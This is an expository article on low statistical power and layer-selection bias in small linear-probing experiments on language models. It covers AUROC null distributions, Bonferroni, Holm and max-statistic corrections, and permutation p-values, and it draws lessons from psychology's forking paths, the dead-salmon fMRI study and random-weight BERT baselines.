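# Statistical power and layer-selection bias in small interpretability experiments

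## How small probing experiments work and where chance enters

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from the numbers inside it. For language models, a standard tool is the probe, a simple classifier that takes those numbers and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. If the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the model represents the property somewhere. Some then use the probe to monitor the model or change its behaviour.

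In many probing experiments, a researcher writes only a dozen or so prompts, fits a probe at every layer of the model and reports the layer where the probe did best. Such an experiment may have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect. It also has layer-selection bias, because the researcher picked the layer for its high score, and that score is on average higher than the same probe would get on fresh data. Scarce data worsens both problems, since noisier scores make real effects harder to detect and let chance raise the best score further.

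### Layers, activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's vector, using that vector and those of the tokens before it. An activation is one token's vector after one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Some larger models have 80 layers or more.

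An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A linear probe is a direction *w* in that space. The probe scores an activation *h* by multiplying each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *w* and adding up the products, written *w·h*. The sum measures how far along the direction the point lies.

To find a direction, researchers often write contrast pairs, which are two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Lyon is a city in France" and "Lyon is a city in Peru". The simplest method subtracts the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. The result, called the difference-of-means direction, needs no training. The other common method is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing,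 2025) describes it as the baseline method for monitoring a model's activations, in which researchers take a labelled dataset, pick a layer and train the classifier.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that the difference of means ignores how much activations vary within each class, whereas logistic regression can give less weight to a direction along which both classes vary widely. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that the choice of method matters less when the classes are far apart. It uses logistic regression to measure separation and mean differences to steer the model.

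Both methods can overfit because the space has so many dimensions. With sixteen prompts and 4,096 axes, some direction almost always separates any eight of the prompts perfectly from the other eight, even if the eight were chosen at random. Logistic regression will find that direction. The difference of means is less prone to this, but the quirks of each prompt still affect the average. A score on the fit set, the prompts used to find the direction, is therefore nearly worthless as evidence, and researchers need a separate test set. Without one, they have to claim less. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces how a model handles choices about pain and pleasure, fits and summarises its probes on the same prompts and accordingly makes no claim that they generalise.

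### How to read an AUROC

The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive item scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 9, 6 and 4, and three false statements the scores 7, 3 and 1. The 9 is higher than all three false statements' scores, and the 6 and the 4 are each higher than two of them. The true statement therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible true-false pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a direction unrelated to truth gives 0.5 on average.

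A meaningless direction scores 0.5 only on average, and a single experiment can score much higher by chance. If the scores are unrelated to truth, each of the 20 ways to distribute six ranks between three true and three false statements is equally likely. One of the 20 gives a perfect 1.0 and four give 0.78 or better, so a meaningless direction has a 5% chance of a perfect score and a 20% chance of at least 0.78. These 20 outcomes form a small null distribution, which is the set of scores that the same analysis gives when no effect is present. Both chances double if the researcher also accepts a direction that ranks the classes backwards, because its sign can always be flipped.

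### From a few pairs to a headline number

In a typical study, a researcher wants to know whether a 32-layer model distinguishes true statements from false ones, and writes eight contrast pairs. The researcher runs the model on all sixteen prompts and saves the activation at the final token, because each position can draw only on the text up to that point and so only the last can carry information from the whole sentence. At each layer, the researcher subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's, which gives 32 directions in total. The researcher then runs the model on twenty new statements and computes an AUROC at each layer, a step called the layer sweep.

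The next step is to plot the score against layer. The score often rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle or later part of the model, and falls towards the end. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found a curve that peaked before the last layer and then declined. The imagined study's write-up reports the peak, stating that the model represents truth at layer 17, with an AUROC of 0.94.

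How much weight that 0.94 deserves depends on the size of the fit set (sixteen prompts), the size of the test set (twenty statements), and the number of analyses (at least 32). Discussions of "sample size" tend to conflate these three quantities.

The size of the fit set determines how noisy the direction is, but the number of prompts needed varies enormously. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes for evaluation awareness, the supposed internal trace of a model being under test. Noël wrapped identical task text in two framings, one that announced an evaluation and one that read like ordinary use, and took the difference of means. A single item gave almost the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On another team's published prompts, whose wording varied from item to item, the cosine for a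 single item was only 0.14. A handful of prompts can therefore be ample if the pairs match tightly. But a stable direction can still depend on the framing text. When Noël changed that text and kept everything else, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.37, a difference that more items under the old framing would not have revealed.

The size of the test set determines how far a direction's score can stray from what it would be on unlimited data. Six test statements give an imprecise score even if the direction was computed from a thousand pairs. If a direction computed from one pair separates ten thousand fresh statements, the small fit set doesn't make that score less reliable.

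The more analyses a researcher runs, the further the best score is likely to be above the typical one. Adding prompts to the fit set does not narrow this gap, but adding test items does, because it reduces the chance variation among the scores being compared.

### Forking paths

Psychologists met the same difficulty before interpretability researchers did. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called it the problem of researcher degrees of freedom, and illustrated it with an absurd result obtained by ordinary methods. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental piece. After an adjustment for the age of each student's father, the Beatles group turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were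 no effect.)

In simulations on pure noise, Simmons and colleagues counted how often such freedom produces a p-value below the customary threshold of 0.05. Choosing between two outcome measures and their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. The rate rose to 14.4% when the analyst could also add ten observations per group, to 30.9% when the analyst could also control for gender, and to 60.7% when the analyst could also drop one of three experimental conditions.

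Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem of trying many analyses and reporting the best one extends to researchers who run only one test, if their choice of test depends on the data. Suppose *y* is the data, φ is the full set of analysis choices, and *T(y; φ)* is the resulting test. A researcher who preregisters fixes φ before seeing *y*, while one who fishes computes *T* for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers do neither, and instead compute a single test, *T(y; φ(y))*, whose details depend on the data. In one of their examples, a published study reported that women near peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. If the pattern had appeared only in pink, that would also have fitted the theory, and the analysis would have been about pink, without anyone needing to run a second test.

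Suppose a probing experiment has no true effect to find, and a researcher tests the final token at one preselected layer with a 5% false-positive rate. If the result is null, the researcher will notice that the final token is only a line break and, sensibly, test the last real word instead. If the two tests are independent, this procedure yields a false positive 9.75% of the time. In more than half of those cases, the first test was positive, so the researcher can truthfully report having run one analysis. The p-value is still wrong, because it must account for what the researcher would have done with other data. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the garden of forking paths as an informal model of research without preregistration, including their own, and reject its use as an accusation of misconduct.

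### The forks in a probing study

The most obvious analysis choice is which layer to use, and the selected layer varies more than a neat plot suggests. When *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* repeated its selection over 50 random splits of the data, it selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and various other layers in the rest. In Noël's reanalysis of an earlier study, resampling the test items moved the peak across 26% of the layer stack in the median case and 83% in the worst.

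Experimenters also choose which token to read activations from. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) first read them at a line break that the chat format places at the end of every prompt, then moved to the last token of the answer. Best-layer accuracy rose from about 93% to 99.2%. The correction was well motivated, as such analysis choices typically are. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* swept five token positions and four measuring points, for a total of twenty places to look in each layer.

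Instead of using one token, a researcher can pool across tokens, for instance by averaging over all of them. Pooling can affect the sign of the separation. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one of six models, Nemotron3-49B, showed separation at the last token only in its earliest layers. Averaging over tokens revealed separation from the middle layers onward, but it was reversed, with an AUROC of about 0.3. Some studies handle reversed separation by scoring the AUROC's distance from 0.5 in either direction, which gives every layer two chances to score well.

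The prompt template may matter most. Noël crossed six evaluation framings with six deployment framings and tested whether larger models in one family scored higher under each of the 36 combinations. With the same models and test items, the correlation between score and size was +0.94 for one combination and −0.82 for another. Each correlation used only four models, which is very few, but the trend for a given framing largely reproduced when Noël refitted it on separate halves of the test items.

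Researchers also choose the metric (accuracy or AUROC) and the model, and they may try three models but write about only one. With 32 layers, three ways of reading the tokens, three templates, two signs and two metrics, there are 1,152 possible analyses per model. These analyses are far from independent because neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the effective number of tries is smaller. The size of the resulting bias can be calculated.

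Analysis choices that depend on the data do less harm when the effect is large and the data plentiful, as Gelman and Loken acknowledge. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer at about 44% of each model's depth before sweeping ten depths. Averaged over their concepts, the chosen layer came within 0.004 AUROC of the best one in all three models. Because this gap was so small and their test sets were large, picking the best layer after the sweep would have barely raised their scores.

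### Why a reported search can be corrected

Suppose the imagined study is reported as a sweep of 32 layers at the final token with one template. Anyone with the data can then shuffle the true and false labels, repeat the entire sweep and record the best score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows how high the best of 32 scores tends to be by chance. This is a max-statistic permutation test. To be significant, the study's 0.94 has to exceed nearly all of these best scores, which are well above 0.5. Searching across layers reduces the study's power somewhat, but the inference is still valid.

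If the study mentions only layer 17, a reader cannot tell whether to compare the 0.94 with one shuffled score, with the best of 32 or with the best of 1,152, and no formula can recover how many scores it was chosen from. This is why Simmons and colleagues mostly proposed disclosure, asking authors to list every variable they collected and every condition they ran.

Omitting even a small detail of the method can prevent others from correcting a score for chance. Noël tried to compute the shuffled-label baseline for a published evaluation-awareness score of 0.211 (measured as distance from 0.5), but found two versions of the prompt format in the released code and no record of which one had produced the result. Under one format the baseline was 0.148, about two standard deviations below the published score. Under the other it was 0.206, which made the score indistinguishable from noise. Across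 twelve ways of filling in details missing from the published description, the choice of details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, an order of magnitude more than the choice of model.

Researchers can also choose layers without using the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) swept all 32 layers but chose among them using only training data. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) fixed its range of layers in a pilot run and registered it, together with the frozen code, before the main analysis. Either method keeps the choice of layer from biasing the final score, but the score can still be biased if the researcher revised a template after looking at the test results.

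### AI agents in the garden

Researchers seldom record the analyses they abandon, so until recently those analyses were mostly invisible. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, made them visible by having AI agents do the work. They mainly compared the agents with 42 human teams from an earlier project, who had analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state and had tended to reach conclusions that matched their politics. Each agent was given a short statement of belief, for or against immigration, and told to analyse the data rigorously. It fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the results of the pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the corresponding groups of human teams. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to welfare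 attitudes, a smaller gap remained, which can only have come from the agents' choices. Little of this showed in the finished reports. Expert reviewers examined 40 of them and passed 31 by majority.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found similar dispersion in nearly 5,000 agent runs on three datasets. However, agent runs may understate how many paths human researchers would consider reasonable. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), all 150 agents chose the same basic method of estimation, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen.

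For probing, the logs may be more useful than the comparison with humans. Agents already do this kind of work (Noël used one throughout the analysis), and trying another template is easy because a run costs only a dollar or two. But an agent can save every attempt, and software can search the code for choices that the write-up omits. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) call these choices silent decisions in *ForkSCOPE*, and their system links each one to the lines of code that implement it. With these records, a reader could rerun the whole search, including the abandoned templates, on shuffled labels.

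## What ten prompts per class and 29 layers can show: a worked calculation

Suppose a researcher has ten true statements, ten false ones and a model with 29 layers, and wants to know whether a probe can separate the two classes at any layer. The conclusions the researcher can draw depend first on whether the twenty statements are used to fit the probe or to test it.

### Fitting and scoring on the same prompts

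A researcher who fits a linear probe to the twenty statements and scores it on the same twenty can expect a perfect result at nearly every layer. Two classes are linearly separable if a flat boundary can put all of one class on one side and all of the other class on the other. In a plane the boundary is a line, and a line can separate any three points, however they are labelled, unless all three lie in a row. A line can fail to separate four points, for example when they are the corners of a square and only opposite corners share a label. More generally, any labelling of up to *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions is linearly separable, provided the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points in a row. For activations with 4,096 entries, that covers up to 4,097 prompts.

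The rule follows from a count that Thomas Cover published in 1965, for which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Consider only boundaries through the origin of an *N*-dimensional space, and let *C(p, N)* be the number of labellings of *p* points that such boundaries can separate. Now add a point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to at least one separable labelling of the new set. It extends to two if a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so *C(p, N − 1)* labellings extend in both ways. This gives

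*C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)*.

Applying the rule repeatedly shows that *C(p, N)* is twice the sum of the first *N* binomial coefficients of *p* − 1. When *p* is no larger than *N*, the sum includes every coefficient, so *C(p, N)* is 2^*p*, the number of possible labellings. An intercept lets a probe move its boundary off the origin, which increases *N* by one in the formula. For four points in a plane and a probe with an intercept, the formula gives 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points form a square, the two inseparable labellings are those that give each pair of opposite corners its own label.

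Separability also declines slowly beyond the limit. When *p* is 2*N*, exactly half of all labellings are still separable, so a random labelling of 8,192 prompts would have a 50% chance of perfect separation in 4,096 dimensions.

Real activations are not scattered at random, but a linear classifier can often separate them perfectly too. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear classifier could reach zero training error on six datasets at each of 28 layers, and it did in 152 of the 168 combinations. On HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech, the classifier separated the training posts perfectly at 26 of 28 layers, yet the best layer's accuracy on held-out posts was only 74% to 79% across the six models tested. Some fits ended with convergence warnings, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic rather than proof. But a classifier with zero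 errors has found a separating boundary, so the unfinished fits are more likely to have made the count too low than too high.

### Chance scores on a test set

Now suppose that the researcher computed the 29 directions from other prompts and uses the twenty statements only as a test set. A direction unrelated to truth puts the statements in an order that has nothing to do with their labels. With *n₁* positive and *n₂* negative items, the ranks of the positives are then a random draw from the numbers 1 to *n₁* + *n₂*, and their sum has a variance of *n₁n₂*(*n₁* + *n₂* + 1)/12. Subtracting a constant from that sum and dividing by *n₁n₂* gives the AUROC, so the standard deviation of a chance AUROC is

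√((*n₁* + *n₂* + 1) / (12 *n₁n₂*)).

The same variance appears in *Stable Feature Selection with Applications to MALDI Imaging Mass Spectrometry Data* (2020), since biologists use the AUROC to screen large numbers of measurements much as interpretability researchers use it to screen layers. With ten items per class, the formula gives a standard deviation of √(21/1200), or about 0.13, so a meaningless direction will quite often score as high as 0.63 or as low as 0.37. The standard deviation falls to 0.061 with 45 items per class and to 0.026 with 250. According to *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics* (2017), chance scores become roughly normal at about 20 items in total, which the hypothetical experiment only just reaches.

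The largest of 29 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. With ten items per class, the best of 29 independent layers that carry no signal will therefore have an average AUROC of 0.5 + 2.03 × 0.132, or about 0.77. This falls to 0.62 with 45 items per class and 0.55 with 250. Reporting the best layer is still current practice. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which looks for signs of correctness in diffusion language models (models that refine a whole passage over several steps), reports the maximum AUROC over layers and states that it used the same scores to pick the layer, without a further holdout.

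Neighbouring layers tend to rank the statements in nearly the same order, which lowers the expected maximum. If all 29 layers gave identical rankings, they would all have the same score, which would average 0.5. Real models fall between this case and full independence. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) shuffled the labels of 45 sentence pairs, and the best of 29 layers averaged 0.588, about what eight independent layers would give.

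Reporting the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC raises the maximum further. With ten items per class, even a single layer then averages 0.61 by chance, because scores below 0.5 are reflected above it. The best of 29 independent layers rises from 0.77 to about 0.81. Ignoring the sign is sometimes justified, for instance when the method that found the direction leaves its sign undetermined, but the null distribution then has to use the same rule.

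### The power of the experiment

Power depends on effect size, so the calculation has to assume one. Suppose a layer carries a modest signal about truth, so that its direction would score 0.65 on unlimited test data.

If the researcher chose the layer in advance and predicted which class would score higher, a one-sided 5% test is appropriate. A score is then significant if it is at least 1.645 null standard deviations above 0.5. With ten prompts per class, the threshold is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.132, or about 0.72. The layer's true value is below this threshold, so its score can reach significance only if chance raises it above the true value.

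How often that happens depends on how widely scores scatter around 0.65. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out the standard error for radiologists, who use the same measure to judge how well a reader of scans tells diseased patients from healthy ones. An AUROC from ten items per class summarises 100 comparisons, but these share the same twenty items, so they are worth less than 100 independent ones. Two further probabilities account for the overlap. *Q₁* is the chance that two random positives both outrank one random negative, and *Q₂* is the chance that one random positive outranks two random negatives. Writing θ for the true AUROC, the squared standard error is

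[θ(1 − θ) + (*n₁* − 1)(*Q₁* − θ²) + (*n₂* − 1)(*Q₂* − θ²)] / (*n₁n₂*).

Both probabilities depend on how the scores are distributed, which is unknown before the experiment. Hanley and McNeil suggested the values that hold for exponential distributions, *Q₁* = θ/(2 − θ) and *Q₂* = 2θ²/(1 + θ), because these gave slightly larger standard errors than the alternatives they tried. The exponential values are not a worst case, as *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024) points out, so the results are approximate. At θ = 0.5 the formula reduces exactly to the null variance above.

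For θ = 0.65, *Q₁* is 0.481 and *Q₂* is 0.512. With ten items per class, the standard error is 0.125. The threshold of 0.72 is 0.54 standard errors above the true value, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by that much about 29% of the time. The experiment therefore has about 29% power, so it would miss a real effect of this size in about seven attempts out of ten.

That assumes a single layer chosen in advance. If the researcher searches all 29 layers, the threshold has to rise, because without a correction the chance that at least one of 29 independent, meaningless layers passes a 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each layer must then pass at 0.05/29, or 0.0017, which requires a score 2.92 null standard deviations above 0.5. With ten items per class, that threshold is 0.89, which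 a layer with a true AUROC of 0.65 reaches about 3% of the time. A hit is more likely if several layers carry the signal, but neighbouring layers tend to pass or fail together.

The same steps give the following figures for larger test sets.

| Test items per class | Chance standard deviation | Average best of 29 independent layers | Threshold, one layer | Power, one layer | Threshold, Bonferroni over 29 | Power, Bonferroni over 29 |
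|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.132 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 29% | 0.89 | 3% |
| 45 | 0.061 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.68 | 31% |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 98% | 0.62 | 78% |
| 250 | 0.026 | 0.55 | 0.54 | over 99% | 0.58 | over 99% |

To detect this effect 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 45 items per class for a single pre-chosen layer and a little over 100 for a corrected search of all 29 layers. Searching the whole model is often worth the extra data. With ten items per class, however, power is already low for a single layer, and the search removes nearly all of it.

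Small experiments can still be useful. With ten items per class, a layer with a true AUROC of 0.9 would pass the single-layer test about 99% of the time and the corrected test a little over half the time. Many published probes score around 0.9. But you can't tell from a high score on a small test set whether the true AUROC is 0.9 or 0.65.

### The winner's curse

With ten prompts per class, an AUROC has to be above about 0.72 to count as significant. If the true AUROC is 0.65, every significant result therefore overstates it. The significant results average about 0.80, which is twice as far above chance as the true value. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it affects even researchers who test one layer and follow every rule, if only significant results get written up. The Bonferroni correction keeps out more false positives but makes the overstatement worse, because a layer with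 a true AUROC of 0.65 must then score 0.89 or higher to pass.

If a second team repeats the experiment at the same size, its scores will again be centred on 0.65, and it will get a significant result only 29% of the time. It may well conclude that the first team's real effect was spurious. With 100 items per class, the threshold for one layer drops to 0.57, well below the true value. Almost all scores are then significant, and their average is within 0.002 of the true value.

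### Three ways to correct for the search

The Bonferroni correction works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 29 × 0.0017 is about 0.05. Multiplying each p-value by 29 and comparing the result with 0.05 is equivalent.

The same calculation applies to the imagined study in which a 32-layer model scored 0.94 on twenty statements. If ten were true and ten false, 94 of the 100 true-false comparisons came out right. There are 184,756 ways to distribute twenty ranks between two groups of ten, and 30 of them score at least that high, which gives a p-value of 0.00016. Multiplying by the study's 32 layers gives 0.005, which is still convincing. If the researcher had tried all 1,152 possible analyses, the corrected value would be 0.19, though that correction is too harsh because the analyses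 overlap heavily.

The Holm correction also starts from the individual p-values, but it is less strict with all but the smallest. The analyst sorts them, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. Take three layers with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Bonferroni turns these into 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12, so only one layer passes. Holm turns them into 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04, so all three pass, with the same guarantee against false positives. This helps identify which layers carry a signal. It doesn't help a study that reports only its best layer, because both methods multiply the smallest p-value by the same number.

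The max-statistic correction compares the real best score with the best scores from sweeps on shuffled labels, so it accounts for overlap between the tests. If neighbouring layers rank the items similarly, they will also do so in the shuffles, and the threshold will be lower than Bonferroni's. If the 29 layers behaved like eight independent ones, power for a true AUROC of 0.65 would rise from 78% to about 89% with 100 items per class. With ten per class it would rise only from 3% to about 8%, so an experiment that small would still need more items.

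### How small a p-value can get

The number of contrast pairs also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With five pairs, the natural way to shuffle is to swap true and false within some of the pairs, which gives 2⁵, or 32, possible labellings, including the real one. Even if the real labelling beats all the others, the p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. If the researcher ignores the sign of the separation, reversing every label gives the same score, so the real labelling always ties with its reverse. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/16, and no result from five pairs can be significant at 5%. A Bonferroni correction over 29 layers requires at least ten pairs, which give 1,024 labellings.

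With more prompts there are too many possible shuffles to run them all, so researchers draw *K* of them at random. If *b* of the shuffled scores equal or exceed the real one, the correct p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*K* + 1), as Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. If there is no effect, the real score is one more draw from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the *K* + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first is therefore 1/(*K* + 1), but *b*/*K* would give a p-value of zero. With 20 shuffles, a researcher who uses *b*/*K* and a 5% threshold will get false positives 9.5% of the time.

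The error matters most when there are many tests, because a p-value of zero stays zero however much a correction multiplies it. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genomics with 30,000 genes, none of which has an effect, and 1,000 shuffles per gene. The faulty formula will give about 30 of these genes a p-value of exactly zero, and they will remain significant after any correction.

With the correct formula, too few shuffles can make a significant result impossible. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, compared a probe at 21 layers with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, which becomes 0.21 when multiplied by 21, so Yen calls that comparison uninformative. Passing a Bonferroni test over 29 layers takes at least 579 shuffles. The max-statistic test gives a single p-value for the whole sweep, so 19 shuffles could just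 reach 0.05, although a few hundred give a much steadier answer. The activations are already on disk, so extra shuffles require only computing time.

### Are more prompts cheap?

Extra prompts are also usually easy to add. A psychologist has to recruit and pay each participant, but an interpretability researcher can write or generate a hundred more statements in an afternoon and run them in minutes. Researchers therefore have little excuse for defending a p-value of 0.03 when they could collect more data and see whether it shrinks.

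If the effect is real, the p-value should shrink as data are added. For a true AUROC of 0.65 at one layer, about 94% of the significant results from 100 items per class have p-values below 0.01, compared with only about 35% from ten per class. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore typical of an experiment that was too small and reached significance by luck, or of one with no effect to find. The safest way to add data is to use the first twenty statements to pick the layer and then score that layer once on new ones. The second test needs no correction for the search across layers, so 45 new items per class give 80% power. Adding a few prompts at a time and retesting after each batch would inflate the false-positive rate, as Simmons and colleagues found in their simulations.

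This argument works well for true and false statements about cities, but less well for the behaviours that safety researchers most want to detect, which may be rare. Yen changed one year in each of a set of biographies, had a model split them into separate factual claims, and looked for cases in which the model put the correct year back. Under a neutral instruction, the model made 1,748 claims from 176 biographies, and only one was a genuine override. At that rate, a hundred positives would require some 17,000 biographies, though a rate based on a single case is very uncertain. The overrides under cautious instructions mostly concerned very famous facts, such as Serena Williams's birth year, and few people are that famous. Using several claims about the same person would not solve the problem, because the claims are not independent.

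Researchers can make a rare behaviour more common by asking for it. When Yen told the model to correct any facts it believed wrong, the rate rose to 4.3% of claims. But a probe fitted or tested on those examples may respond to the instruction, or to the model's obedience, so its score may not hold for overrides that nobody requested.

Adding negative examples doesn't help much either, although they are plentiful. With ten positives and a thousand negatives, the chance standard deviation of the AUROC falls only from 0.132 to 0.092, and the power to detect a true 0.65 at one pre-chosen layer rises from 29% to about 50%. Further negatives add almost nothing, because the remaining scatter comes from the ten positives.

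## Probes on a randomly initialised BERT

A researcher studying a model with 29 layers can look for a signal in 29 places. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the analysis tests each one. Neuroscientists therefore encountered the problems of searching many places early and on a large scale, and interpretability researchers have borrowed one of their best-known warnings.

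### The dead salmon and the weather station

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. They compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, compared with about eight that chance alone would produce. Several of the 16 formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. The usual preprocessing averages neighbouring voxels, which makes false positives clump together and look like a brain region. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no voxel was significant, even when the permitted error rate was 25%.

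All the major software packages already offered such corrections. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 relevant studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* used them, but only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session did.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues criticised a related practice that exaggerates effect sizes, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate with a trait and then report the correlation in those voxels from the same data. Some studies had reported correlations as high as 0.96 between brain activity and a personality trait, although both measurements are so noisy that even a perfect relationship should show up as about 0.74. Vul and colleagues asked 55 teams how they had obtained their correlations. Of the 53 that replied, 28 had selected voxels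 in this way.

Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with ten subjects and 10,000 voxels. With so few subjects, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass the threshold they used, so every voxel that passes appears strongly correlated with the trait. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because the noise unrelated to the trait cancels out. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature at a weather station in Alaska.

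In a layer sweep, correcting for the number of layers guards against false positives, but it doesn't remove the bias in the best layer's AUROC. One of the remedies Vul and colleagues proposed was to choose voxels on half of the data and measure the correlation on the other half. Similarly, a layer can be chosen on one half and its AUROC measured on the other.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and said it wrongly cast suspicion on the field's standard significance tests. That is a fair defence of the tests when researchers apply them properly, but it doesn't make a correlation of 0.96 a fair estimate.

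Strict correction also has drawbacks. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) object to brain images that hide everything below the corrected threshold. In one of their examples, such an image showed a single active region on the right side of the brain, while the full results showed weaker activity in the matching region on the left. They recommend fading the weaker results instead of deleting them. The equivalent in a probing study is to plot every layer's score beside the range expected by chance, rather than only list the layers that pass.

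### Sentiment in an untrained model

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised), Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues replaced the salmon with an untrained language model. They used BERT, which Google released in 2018 and whose standard version has 12 layers. Every neural network starts with random weights, which training then adjusts, so a BERT with random weights has learned nothing about language.

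Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a randomly initialised BERT and averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence. At each layer, they tested whether the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, correlated with the sentiment of the review (positive or negative). They used a threshold of p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple comparisons across layers and components, and found several significant correlations. A simple probe also predicted sentiment above chance in cross-validation, which tests the probe on each part of the data after fitting it on the other parts.

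As Méloux and colleagues say, a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes this artefact. But no information about the photographs reached the dead salmon's brain, whereas an untrained BERT's activations depend on the text. The random weights give each word an arbitrary but fixed vector, so the average over a sentence still reflects which words are in it. A probe can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with negative reviews. Because the activations contain this information, a probe trained on enough sentences will reliably beat chance, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

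### Random weights as a null distribution

Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing a trained model with untrained copies of itself instead of with random guessing. The test works as follows.

1. Run the analysis on the trained model and record a score *T*, such as the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences.
2. Give the same architecture new random weights and rerun the whole analysis, including the fitting of a new probe.
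3. Repeat this *B* times, which gives *B* null scores.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of null scores at least as high as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

This is the formula that Phipson and Smyth recommend for shuffled labels, with random models in place of shuffles.

If the researcher searched for the best layer, "the whole analysis" has to include that search, as it does in the max-statistic test. Méloux and colleagues instead report results for each layer separately. They use 100 random models, which is too few for any result to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers.

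Randomising BERT's weights removes only what the model learned in training and leaves the link between each text and its label in place. Shuffling the labels breaks that link, so a probe can beat the shuffled-label baseline by using anything in the text that predicts the label, even a single word.

Méloux and colleagues list several other nulls, including partly trained models, models with only some of their weights randomised, and random rotations of the activations. Some of these are useless for testing certain claims. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change a typical linear probe's score, because the refitted probe rotates its direction to match. A rotation would be a good test of a claim about individual neurons, because it mixes each neuron with all the others.

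### Three tasks compared with untrained models

The first of three experiments repeated the sentiment task with 1,000 sentences, on the trained BERT and on 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but Méloux and colleagues could not statistically distinguish any layer's result from those of the random models. A conventional write-up would have reported that BERT represents sentiment at every layer, but the probes might have been detecting little more than the words.

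BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, though it never became statistically significant. Film reviews are also easy to classify from their vocabulary, so training has little room to improve on the null. A larger test might well find a difference.

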